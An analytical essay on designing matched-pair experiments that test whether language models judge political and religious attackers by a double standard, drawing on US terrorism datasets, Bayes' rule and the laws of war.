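Left-wing and right-wing attackers in the United States have tended to act differently. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a dataset of terrorist attacks and plots since 1994. Its *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) counts 13 people killed in left-wing attacks over the past decade, compared with 112 in right-wing attacks and 82 in jihadist ones. Ten of the 13 were police officers ambushed by gunmen. Of the 35 left-wing attacks, 20 used fire, sometimes at night against largely empty buildings. If there were about 20 right-wing attacks and plots a year, each killed roughly 0.6 people on average, compared with 0.3 for each left-wing incident. A model given only the words "a right-wing activist attacked a government office" therefore has some basis for predicting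 more deaths than if the activist were left-wing.

But the pattern changes quickly. In the first half of 2025, CSIS counted five left-wing incidents and one right-wing incident, the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents had outnumbered right-wing ones. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) objected that five events cannot support a trend and that CSIS had not explained how it chose them. CSIS apparently left out a 17-year-old neo-Nazi accused of killing his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate President Trump. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) counts that case as white supremacist violence. The case also shows that inferring an attacker's politics from the target can be misleading.

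聯合新聞網's *白宮槍擊案震撼各界…美國反政府暴力創30年新高 極左派攻擊數首超極右* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on a Wall Street Journal analysis of CSIS data, gives a fuller count for 2025. Of 20 attacks and plots against the government, 10 came from the far left and 8 from the far right. Far-right attackers killed three people that year, and far-left attackers killed one.

According to the public radio station KWBU (2025), the United States has no official, unified public database of domestic terrorism, so each research group sets its own rules for what to count. Zoschak and Keneally found 74 attacks and plots in 2025, with 50 deaths. CSIS found 40 attacks and 31 deaths, according to WaterISAC's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* (2026). Kane's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2026) describes the widest collection, which has 2,976 crimes for 2023 to 2025 because it includes hate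 crimes and violence in schools and workplaces.

Many attackers fit neither left nor right. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman, Margolis and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers in the United States often hold niche or blended ideologies. Zoschak and Keneally could not identify a clear motive in 32 of their 74 cases. They linked seven to causes traditionally associated with the left, up from two in 2024, but their dataset does not use the categories left and right. They classed the cases of two school attackers who had engaged with neo-Nazi ideology as nihilistic violence, because the attacks did not seek to advance a white supremacist goal. Coders who gave more weight to beliefs would count both as right-wing.

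Critics on the right complain of omissions too. An opinion piece, *Debunking the Data That Claims to Show Most Political Violence Comes From the Right*, reports that a search of the Prosecution Project, a University of Cincinnati database of felony cases, found no entry for the man accused of killing Charlie Kirk. It also argues that deaths in the 2020 riots should count as left-wing violence. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* rejects that argument because the 19 most prominent killings were mainly ordinary crimes or cases in which police or property owners shot looters.

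Cato's own count covers killings by non-state attackers on US soil from 1975 to 2025. Two attacks, those of 11 September 2001 and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, largely determine which ideology looks deadliest:

| Attacks included | All killings | Islamist | Right-wing | Left-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,577 | 3,118 (87%) | 363 (10%) | 68 (2%) |
| Without 9/11 | 598 | 139 (23%) | 363 (61%) | 68 (11%) |
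| Without 9/11 and Oklahoma City | 430 | 139 (32%) | 195 (45%) | 68 (16%) |

Four coders classified the attackers separately and agreed 95.7% of the time. They therefore applied the categories consistently, but the categories could still be wrong. For example, Cato's right-wing category includes "incel" attackers, who blame women for their lack of sexual partners, though Cato acknowledges that readers may disagree.

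No database has a full count for 2026 yet, but coders already disagree about that year's attacks. In May, two teenagers killed three people at a San Diego mosque. CSIS's *San Diego Mosque Shooting Marks a Deadly First in the United States* says this was apparently the first ideologically motivated lethal attack on an American mosque this century. Lawfare, a site about national security law, describes it as tied for the deadliest terrorist attack of Trump's second term. Lawfare must be leaving out the 2025 attack on a Latter-day Saints meetinghouse in Michigan, which killed four and which CSIS counts as terrorism. Cato puts the Michigan attacker, who hated Mormons, under "unknown/other", while Just Security describes him as apparently a conservative. Reclassifying the attack as far-right would raise the far right's death toll for 2025 from three to seven.

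HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat* draws on profiles of 556 far-left radicals. It doesn't support a simple story of either a surge or a decline, and it recommends classifying new cases individually.

### From a base rate to a verdict

Even a disputed base rate can help with a guess about an unknown attacker. Suppose that someone firebombs a government office at night and escapes. If only the left ($L$) and the right ($R$) are possible, Bayes' rule gives the odds after learning that the attacker used fire ($f$):

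$$\frac{P(L\mid f)}{P(R\mid f)}=\frac{P(f\mid L)}{P(f\mid R)}\times\frac{P(L)}{P(R)}$$

CSIS's figures put $P(f\mid L)$, the chance that a left-wing attacker uses fire, at 20/35, or 57%. For illustration, we assume that the figure for right-wing attackers is 20%. Over the past decade the right averaged about 20 incidents a year and the left about 4, which gives a 36% chance that the attacker is left-wing. Using the 2025 counts of attacks and plots against the government, 10 from the left and 8 from the right, raises the chance to 78%. Either guess would be defensible if the model's answer included its reasons and stated the uncertainty.

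When a text identifies the attacker, a model doesn't need a base rate to guess who did it. The base rate is then relevant to the severity score only as evidence about other facts the text omits, such as the van driver's motive. If the description is complete, the base rate is irrelevant. For example, when a text states that a fire scorched a door and that the arsonist wanted to hurt nobody, the score should not be harsher because other right-wing attackers killed 112 people, since that would blame the arsonist for those attackers' crimes.

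Courts also consider whether an offender is likely to attack again, and ideology may help predict that. A prison sentence can therefore combine blame for the act with protection against the next one, which is a reason to prefer a severity score in these experiments. Researchers can ask for a forecast separately. Incident counts are poor evidence for such forecasts, because they show what share of attackers belonged to a group, not what share of the group attacks. Cato counts only 208 killers of all ideologies in 51 years. None of these counts measures how often attackers attack again.

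A better argument for different verdicts is based on motive. CSIS's definition of right-wing terrorism includes violence for racial supremacy, and many legal systems punish crimes more severely when hatred of a group motivated them. The label "right-wing" may therefore suggest an aggravating motive. But a model that treats racial hatred as aggravating should do so whether the attacker is labeled left-wing or right-wing. Cato classifies black supremacist and anti-white attackers as left-wing, and its dataset includes Colin Ferguson, who murdered six people on a New York commuter train in 1993 while carrying notes that expressed hatred of whites and Asians. A swap experiment can test whether a model is consistent by stating the hatred in both texts.

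Some causes might also justify violence. Cato describes interviews in which Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist, found that many people who had endorsed political violence were thinking of cases such as the American Revolution or the French Resistance. A model that judges a resistance fighter and an agent of the occupying power differently may have judged the causes correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing causes that both sides may lawfully pursue in the same democracy, such as stricter and looser immigration rules. A model that then excuses one arson because it prefers the arsonist's policy is clearly showing political bias.

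### A faith mentioned and a faith as the motive

A text can mention an attacker's views on religion even when they had nothing to do with the attack. In 2017 Devin Kelley, a vocal critic of Christianity, murdered 26 people in a Texas church. Cato leaves this attack out of its count because the motive was a dispute with his estranged wife's family, who often attended the church. Robert Aaron Long, by contrast, killed eight people at spas in the Atlanta area in 2021 because he wanted to eliminate sexual temptation, in line with his fundamentalist Christianity. Cato counts this attack, though it calls the decision controversial.

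Some evidence falls between these cases. Prosecutors allege that Rahmanullah Lakanwal shouted "Allahu Akbar" while shooting at two National Guard members in Washington in November 2025. No publicly available writing or affiliation points to an ideological motive, and investigators described depression and war trauma. Cato provisionally classified the attack as Islamist, though its coders disagreed over whether the shout was enough evidence. A model that read about the shout could reasonably raise its estimate of a religious motive, but it would have no reason to do so if it read only that the attacker was a Muslim.

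Researchers can test this difference by giving a Muslim ($M$) and a Christian ($C$) attacker a private motive, such as unpaid wages, in one pair of texts and a religious motive in another. With $v$ as the average severity score, the effect to examine is

$$I=(v_{M,\text{faith}}-v_{M,\text{private}})-(v_{C,\text{faith}}-v_{C,\text{private}})$$

Suppose the model gives both men 7.5 when the motive is private, but gives the Muslim 8.5 and the Christian 7.8 when it is religious. The religious motive then adds 1.0 for the Muslim and 0.3 for the Christian, so $I$ is 0.7. An experiment with only private motives would have found no gap. The model might also have assumed that the Muslim belonged to an organization, so both texts should state that the attacker acted alone. For an atheist, the equivalent of the religious motive is one that comes from conviction, such as a wish to drive religion out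 of the town.

The prompt also needs to explain the choice of target, because a Muslim attack on a mosque may otherwise look like a mistake. Stating a sectarian motive makes the attack plausible. CSIS describes a 2022 case in which Islamic State supporters planned to shoot worshippers at a Shia mosque near Chicago because they regarded Shia Muslims as apostates. The Christian version can use a dispute between two churches.

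### Soldiers, police and rebels

The case for judging states differently rests on authority. Thomas Aquinas, a founder of the just war tradition, held that a just war needs a sovereign's authority as well as a just cause and a right intention. If any group could decide for itself to take up arms, every grievance might start a war. A government can, at least in principle, answer to courts and voters, restrain its troops and make a peace that they will keep. For similar reasons, the police have powers of arrest that no militia has.

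Under the laws of war, a verdict can also depend on combatant status. In a war between states, a soldier who kills an enemy soldier within the rules commits no crime. Rebels in a civil war have no such immunity under international law, and their government may try them for murder or treason even if they attacked only soldiers. A model could therefore be right to call a rebel ambush of an army patrol illegal under national law and an army ambush of rebels legal.

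Neither argument permits attacks on civilians. Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which covers civil wars, binds "each Party to the conflict" and forbids the murder of people taking no active part in the fighting, including prisoners. An army captain and a rebel commander who shoot captives break the same rule. The strict view is therefore right about states and armed groups as well when the act is killing prisoners or massacring villagers, at least on whether the act was a war crime.

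Philosophers also dispute how much authority matters when the victims are soldiers. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another, whichever side has the just cause. Jeff McMahan denied this in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that people who fight for an unjust cause wrong the soldiers they kill. If McMahan is right, a rebel against a murderous government may have a better moral claim than the troops who defend it, even though national law favours the troops.

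States can also abuse a presumption in their favour. A government can call its opponents terrorists, pass a law to detain them, and describe shooting demonstrators as law enforcement. A model that treats official authority as sufficient justification would accept all of this. Cato separates the question of whether an act is terrorism from whether it is wrong. It does not count killings by states as terrorism, but it calls American strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean probably a war crime and says that the ethics of an act do not depend on whether a state committed it.

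One could hold the police to a higher standard than a gang, because the police have a duty to protect the people they harm and a legal power that their victims can't lawfully resist. A model that judges the police more harshly is then not necessarily biased against the state. People can disagree about that standard when they judge how wrong an act was, but legality has firmer answers. Researchers should therefore ask separately whether the act broke national law, whether it broke the laws of war and how wrong it was.

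### Separating information from a double standard

A researcher can extend the earlier comparison, with and without a stated motive, to other missing facts:

1. Run matched pairs that contain only the identity and the bare act.
2. Add the motive, target, legal position and harm, in the same words for both identities, and measure how far the gap shrinks.
3. Replace the identities with a pair that should not matter, such as a cyclist and a chess player.
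4. Reverse the victim, so that each kind of attacker strikes each side.

The table uses invented numbers to show the signed gap in scores between right-wing and left-wing attackers, in points out of 10. Model 1 uses the political label only as information, and Model 2 has a pure double standard.

| What the text contains | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and bare act | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Motive added | +0.5 | +0.8 |
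| Motive and target added | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Motive, target, legality and harm added | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| All of these, with the victim reversed | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Cyclist and chess player instead | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first row cannot distinguish the two models. A real model would probably lie between them. If its gap shrank from 0.8 to 0.3 points when the text included all four facts, about 0.5 points would have come from the model's assumptions about those facts, and 0.3 would remain to be explained. With 200 pairs and the run-to-run variation assumed in the first section, each gap has a standard error of 0.08, so the standard error of their difference is $0.08\sqrt{2}\approx 0.11$. A drop of 0.5 is far too large to be noise from repeated runs, although variation between stories would add some uncertainty.

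The added facts can also shrink a gap just by pushing every score close to 10. They also lengthen the text, which makes the label a smaller part of the prompt, so a control version should add the same amount of irrelevant detail, such as the weather. A gap may persist because the model's answer assumes a different motive from the one stated. The researcher can check this by asking the model in a separate conversation why the attacker acted.

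If an irrelevant pair of identities also produces a gap, part of the political gap may come from the words themselves. A gap that remains after all these steps could still reflect a fact that nobody thought to include, but each relevant fact that fails to close the gap makes a double standard more likely.

An information effect can also be unfair. The model's assumptions may be out of date or false, perhaps because of lopsided news coverage. For example, a model trained mostly on text from before 2025 may expect far more right-wing incidents than left-wing ones. Researchers can compare the motives and casualties a model assumes with incident data, provided they report which dataset they used. Even an accurate assumption can be unfair to an individual. A court would not convict one arsonist of intent to kill just because other members of the same movement had that intent. When a description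 is thin, a model can often do better by naming the facts it would need.

### Equal verdicts and mistaken verdicts

If a model judges the burning of an occupied house to be justified whichever side does it, its signed gap is zero, but both verdicts are wrong. A model that refuses to judge either fire also has no gap, but its users learn nothing. Equal verdicts are also wrong when they ignore a real difference between the acts, such as that between an arrest and a kidnapping. An experiment should therefore include acts with a clear right answer and some pairs that ought to get different verdicts, such as a deliberate fire and an accidental one.

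When the verdicts differ, the gap does not show which one is mistaken. Suppose a model gives an arson 8 points when the attacker is right-wing and 6 when the attacker is left-wing. It may be too harsh on the right or too lenient on the left. If the arson deserves a 7, both scores are wrong in opposite directions, and if it deserves a 9, the model is too lenient with both attackers.

A version without a label helps only a little. If it also scores 8, the left-wing label lowers the score, but the 8 could still be wrong, or the model may have assumed that the unlabelled attacker was right-wing. To decide which score is correct, the researcher needs a standard from outside the model. For legality, this can be a statute or treaty. For severity, it could be a panel drawn from both parties, since Phillips and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans rank violent acts in much the same order.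 Without such a standard, a developer who closes the gap by lowering the 8 to a 6 may end up with two wrong scores instead of one.
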